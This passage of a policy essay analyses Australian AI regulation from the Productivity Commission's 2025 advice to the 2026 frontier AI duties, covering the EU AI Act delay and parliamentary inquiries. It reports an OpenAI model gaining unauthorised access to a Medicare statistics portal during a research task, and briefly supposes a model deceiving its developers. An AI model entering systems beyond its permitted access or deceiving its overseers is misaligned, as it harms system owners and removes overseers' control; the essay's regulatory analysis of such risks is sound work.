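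To be a regulation taker, a country also needs a dominant set of rules to adopt, and the Commission found none. The interim report described AI-specific regulation as "relatively rare globally", based on a table that listed only the EU, the American states, Canada and Japan. The table omitted South Korea, whose parliament had passed a broad AI law in December 2024, months after the EU Act came into force. That law was one of the clearest signs that another country was following Europe.

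The final report has a much better comparison. The Productivity Commission classified the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and weighted them by GDP. It split the United States by state because some states have AI laws and the federal government does not.

| Position in December 2025 | Where | Share of OECD GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific law passed | Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, most American states and others | 49% |
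| Narrow law | Japan, California, Texas and Utah | 16% |
| Broad law | 22 EU members, South Korea and Colorado | 35% |

So places with about half of the OECD's economic output had passed some AI-specific law, and the Commission no longer called such laws rare, saying instead that there was "no international consensus". Of the 38 OECD countries, 23 had a broad law, but 22 of those share a single EU law. Outside the EU, only South Korea and Colorado had passed a law that the Commission considered broad, and Colorado had already postponed its law to June 2026. The Commission was therefore right that few governments had copied Europe, although the European market is so large that many AI companies have to follow its rules anyway. The table also leaves out China, which is not an OECD member.

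### The delay in Europe

In August 2025, the Commission noted press reports that the EU might pause parts of its AI Act after pressure from industry. Some of the technical standards were also unfinished. The EU later postponed part of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026.

The amendment delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review noted. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

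The rest of the Act largely stands, with its overall structure and risk-based approach intact, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU also extended the Act in places. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. Transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital omnibus on AI*.

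The delay confirms the Commission's doubts about the timetable and suggests that a government should have its standards and regulators ready before a detailed AI law takes effect. The law firm CMS attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. Australia could have had the same problems if it had rushed the guardrails. But these problems of preparation do not show that the high-risk duties would have harmed innovation or that existing law would have been enough. The EU also set new dates for its duties, whereas the Commission proposed a pause without setting any dates.

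Because of the delay, evidence about the cost of the high-risk duties will not be available before 2028. Evidence about general-purpose AI could come sooner. The EU's rules for those models have applied since 2 August 2025, three days before the Commission published its interim report and objected to treating such models as high-risk by default. The Commission's summary of the Act omitted those rules, although they were the closest foreign counterpart to the part of the Australian proposal that worried it most.

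## What did the government do with the advice?

The government settled its policy before the Commission finished its advice. Ministers released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 (*Australian govt releases national AI plan*), eight days before the commissioners signed off their final report. The plan relied on existing, mostly technology-neutral law, and the government moved away from the mandatory guardrails. In the final report, published on 19 December, the Commission called the guardrails the government's "previous proposal".

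This was close to what the Commission had asked for in August, but the timing alone does not show that the Commission caused it, and business groups had also been asking for much the same thing. The government had received the opposite advice from a Senate committee on AI, which in November 2024 called for a dedicated law for the whole economy, the most far-reaching of the industry department's three legal options. The committee also wanted the list of high-risk uses to explicitly include general-purpose models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). The government did not table its response until 1 April 2026, four months after the plan had adopted a different approach (Australian Government, 2026).

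### What the plan put in place of the guardrails

The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, commits the government to keep updating the law and to introduce "targeted laws where needed". Like the Commission, the government called for protections that are proportionate and based on risk. But "where needed" is a looser condition than "last resort". A minister could meet it by pointing to a harm, without first showing that a technology-neutral law would fail.

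The government wrote that it would monitor AI and "respond to challenges as they arise", in a passage quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. That approach depends on noticing challenges early, and the government gave much of this job to a new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million to set it up. Industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister Andrew Charlton had announced the institute on 25 November 2025. The institute would test new AI systems, monitor risks and share what it learned, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* reported that it would also work directly with industry regulators.

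Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected the institute to help hold technology companies to account and ensure that they obeyed Australian law. That was optimistic, because the institute's announced functions were testing, monitoring and advice. Regulators would have to handle enforcement under other laws. If no existing law covered a problem, the institute could only report it.

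### From three draft recommendations to two

The Commission's final recommendations on AI regulation differ from the drafts in three ways.

The request for a pause disappeared. The government had dropped the proposal, so there was nothing left to pause.

The last-resort rule partly replaced the call for a pause. The Productivity Commission now wrote that the rule covered "whole-of-economy regulation such as the EU AI Act" and the guardrails, neither of which the draft rule had named.

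The final version made the test for AI-specific rules easier to pass. Under the draft, the government could consider such rules only where existing frameworks could not be adapted and technology-neutral regulation was "not feasible". The final version changed the second condition to require only that technology-neutral rules "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm".

This change is substantial because a technology-neutral law is nearly always feasible, so the draft test would have excluded AI-specific rules almost everywhere. For example, Parliament has shown that a technology-neutral offence of sharing sexual images without consent is feasible, and under the draft test that might have ended the discussion. Under the final test, the government could ask whether the offence reduces the number of deepfakes enough and, if it does not, consider duties for the developers of image generators.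 The Commission therefore made a concession to its critics, but it kept the burden of proof on anyone who wanted AI-specific rules.

### How far the reviews had got

By December 2025, agencies had finished reviews of health, medical devices and consumer law, only the last of these since August. The three reviews covered a small part of the law that the Commission wanted reviewed. In its final report, the Commission still asked the government to begin the missing reviews "immediately", and stated in the heading of its first recommendation that the reviews "need to be expanded and completed".

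After finishing a review, the government still had to publish it and act on it to meet the final recommendation.

Some later policy did fit the Commission's order of preference. In July 2026, ministers published a list of AI safety priorities, presented as a way to "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts". The first, according to GovTechReview's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026), was to legislate a digital duty of care, which would require online services to protect their users from foreseeable harm. The duty would apply whether or not the harm came from AI, so it is the kind of technology-neutral law that the Commission preferred. But it was still a plan in July 2026.

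### The change of direction in July 2026

By then, the government had also decided to write laws about AI itself. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and legislation would reach parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

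The word "pivot" is fair, although the standards had little in common with the guardrails. Albanese talked mainly about data centres' energy use, payment for Australian artists and writers, and dependence on "foreign monopolies". State and territory leaders then discussed the plan with him and agreed that the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land need managing, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet*.

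On copyright, the government moved away from the Commission's advice. In December, the Commission had called changing the law "premature" and recommended that the government watch the market for three years before deciding whether to hold a review. Seven months later, Albanese signalled possible reforms to give artists and media more control over their work, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

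In the speech, Albanese promised AI legislation eight weeks before the government learned of a security incident, so the incident did not prompt the promise.

### The Medicare incident

In September 2026, Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June and OpenAI told the government by email on 10 September, 84 days later, according to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI had known since August, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

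Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy and said there was a clear indication that no personal details had been obtained. So the argument for new law rested more on the delay, and on what a similar incident might do in a more sensitive system, than on the damage done.

Both Houses had already set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice, which Xinhua summarised in *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

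OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. A year earlier, the Commission had worried that AI rules would deter companies. OpenAI, the company most directly affected, accepted the reporting rule, though it was in a weak position to object.

### The announcement of 10 November

The government had also ordered a rapid review of its arrangements for AI-driven cyber incidents. The prime minister's department ran the review with the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute and several security bodies. On 10 November, the government published and accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings.

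By accepting the reviewers' recommendations, the government agreed only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents and to explore ways of protecting companies that report incidents and near misses. It also agreed to look at options for criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop harm done by its model. Home Affairs minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

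Albanese went further than the reviewers on the same day. He announced that legislation would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and create a regulator to enforce them, with significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The Guardian's list of the duties, as Bot Mutiny gave it, has companies:

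- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage the serious risks of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The reports differ on how firm this list is. Xinhua wrote that the standards "will require" evaluation, security controls and notification, while the Guardian wrote that the government would consider the six obligations. Until there is a bill, it seems safest to treat only the regulator and the general aim as decided.

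It is also unclear how well the penalties would work. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and argued for making their leaders criminally liable. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

The joint committee delivered its final report two weeks later, with more than 40 recommendations. It covered subjects from copyright payments to a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported training frontier models in Australia, but wanted conditions on the companies doing so and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. For the second time in a year, the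 government had announced its main decision before its advisers finished, although this time it had their early advice.

### How the new duties differ from the guardrails

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers and deployers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers the duty | A high-risk use, or a general-purpose model | Being a frontier AI company |
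| What they must do about risk | Manage risks, test, monitor and pass a conformity assessment | Manage serious risks, keep models secure and allow independent evaluation |
| What they must disclose | An accountability process, AI's part in decisions, and records for outside checks | Safety frameworks, and incidents to the government |
| Who enforces | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal route | A new AI safety regulator |

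The guardrails and the 2026 duties differ most in who they bind. Under the guardrails, an employer that uses software to reject job applicants would have been a deployer of high-risk AI, and would have had to tell applicants about the software and give them a way to contest the result. The 2026 duties do not apply to the employer, and they apply to the software's developer only if it is also a frontier company.

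For the frontier companies, however, the government has brought back much of what it dropped. The new duties would apply regardless of how a model was used, like those in the 2024 proposal for general-purpose models, an approach the Commission had opposed. They would bind fewer companies, but how many fewer will depend on how the bill defines "frontier", a question the department struggled with in 2024.

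The new list also includes developers telling the government when their models do something harmful, which none of the ten guardrails clearly required. If the guardrails had been law in June 2026, they might have made the Medicare incident less likely, but it isn't clear they would have shortened the 84 days.

Charlton explains the split by dividing AI safety into two "horizons". The first covers everyday matters such as chatbots that children use, AI in medical devices, surveillance of workers and automated decisions about welfare payments. The second covers frontier risks. Government policy on the first still looks much like the Commission's advice, but the government has chosen AI-specific law for the second.

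### Do the new duties pass the last-resort test?

There is a good case that the duties pass both parts of the Commission's final test. Most existing law applies to a particular use or sector, or after somebody has caused harm. No sector regulator is responsible for what a model can do while its developer is still training it. It is also hard to imagine a technology-neutral version of a duty to let outsiders evaluate a frontier model. A law that made every manufacturer submit every product for independent testing would cost far more than one that covered only a few AI companies.

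The Medicare incident strengthens this argument. According to White, the model was researching health and medical statistics at the time. An agency reviewing uses of AI one by one would almost certainly have classed that use as harmless. The risk came from the model's behaviour, which the intended use gave little reason to expect.

The duties would also meet another Commission condition, that new rules should add little to what large economies already require. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them, secure them and report serious incidents. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Most of the companies Australia wants to regulate already have to do much of this elsewhere.

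The case that the government bypassed the test is mainly about process. The Commission wanted a published review of existing law before any AI-specific rule. The rapid review took less than two months and, judging by the title of PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, covered the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident. It may have examined whether existing law could be adapted, but the findings are unpublished, so nobody outside government can check. The government also announced the new regulator on the same day it accepted advice to explore options for criminal law, so it chose part of the remedy before officials had finished examining the alternatives.

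Some of those alternatives look workable. The reviewers themselves suggested protecting AI companies that report incidents, using the existing "Limited Use" protections for cyber incidents as a model. If that scheme can be copied, perhaps it can also be extended to require any company whose software enters a government system without permission to report it within days. This rule would be technology-neutral and would have covered the Medicare incident. It would not cover a near miss inside a laboratory, or a model that deceived its developers without entering anyone else's system.

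The test's wording is also a problem, because the Commission would allow AI-specific rules "only for use cases of AI" that meet both conditions, and the new duties do not depend on any particular use. Read literally, the test would exclude those duties however serious the risk. That seems to be a flaw in the test more than in the duties, because the Commission designed the test for harms that a regulator can tie to a particular use.

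Independent evaluation and published safety frameworks therefore probably pass the Commission's substantive test, since no technology-neutral rule would achieve the same result. Incident reporting is less clear. The government could still follow the Commission's process for all of them, because it has until 2027 to publish an analysis of where existing law falls short.
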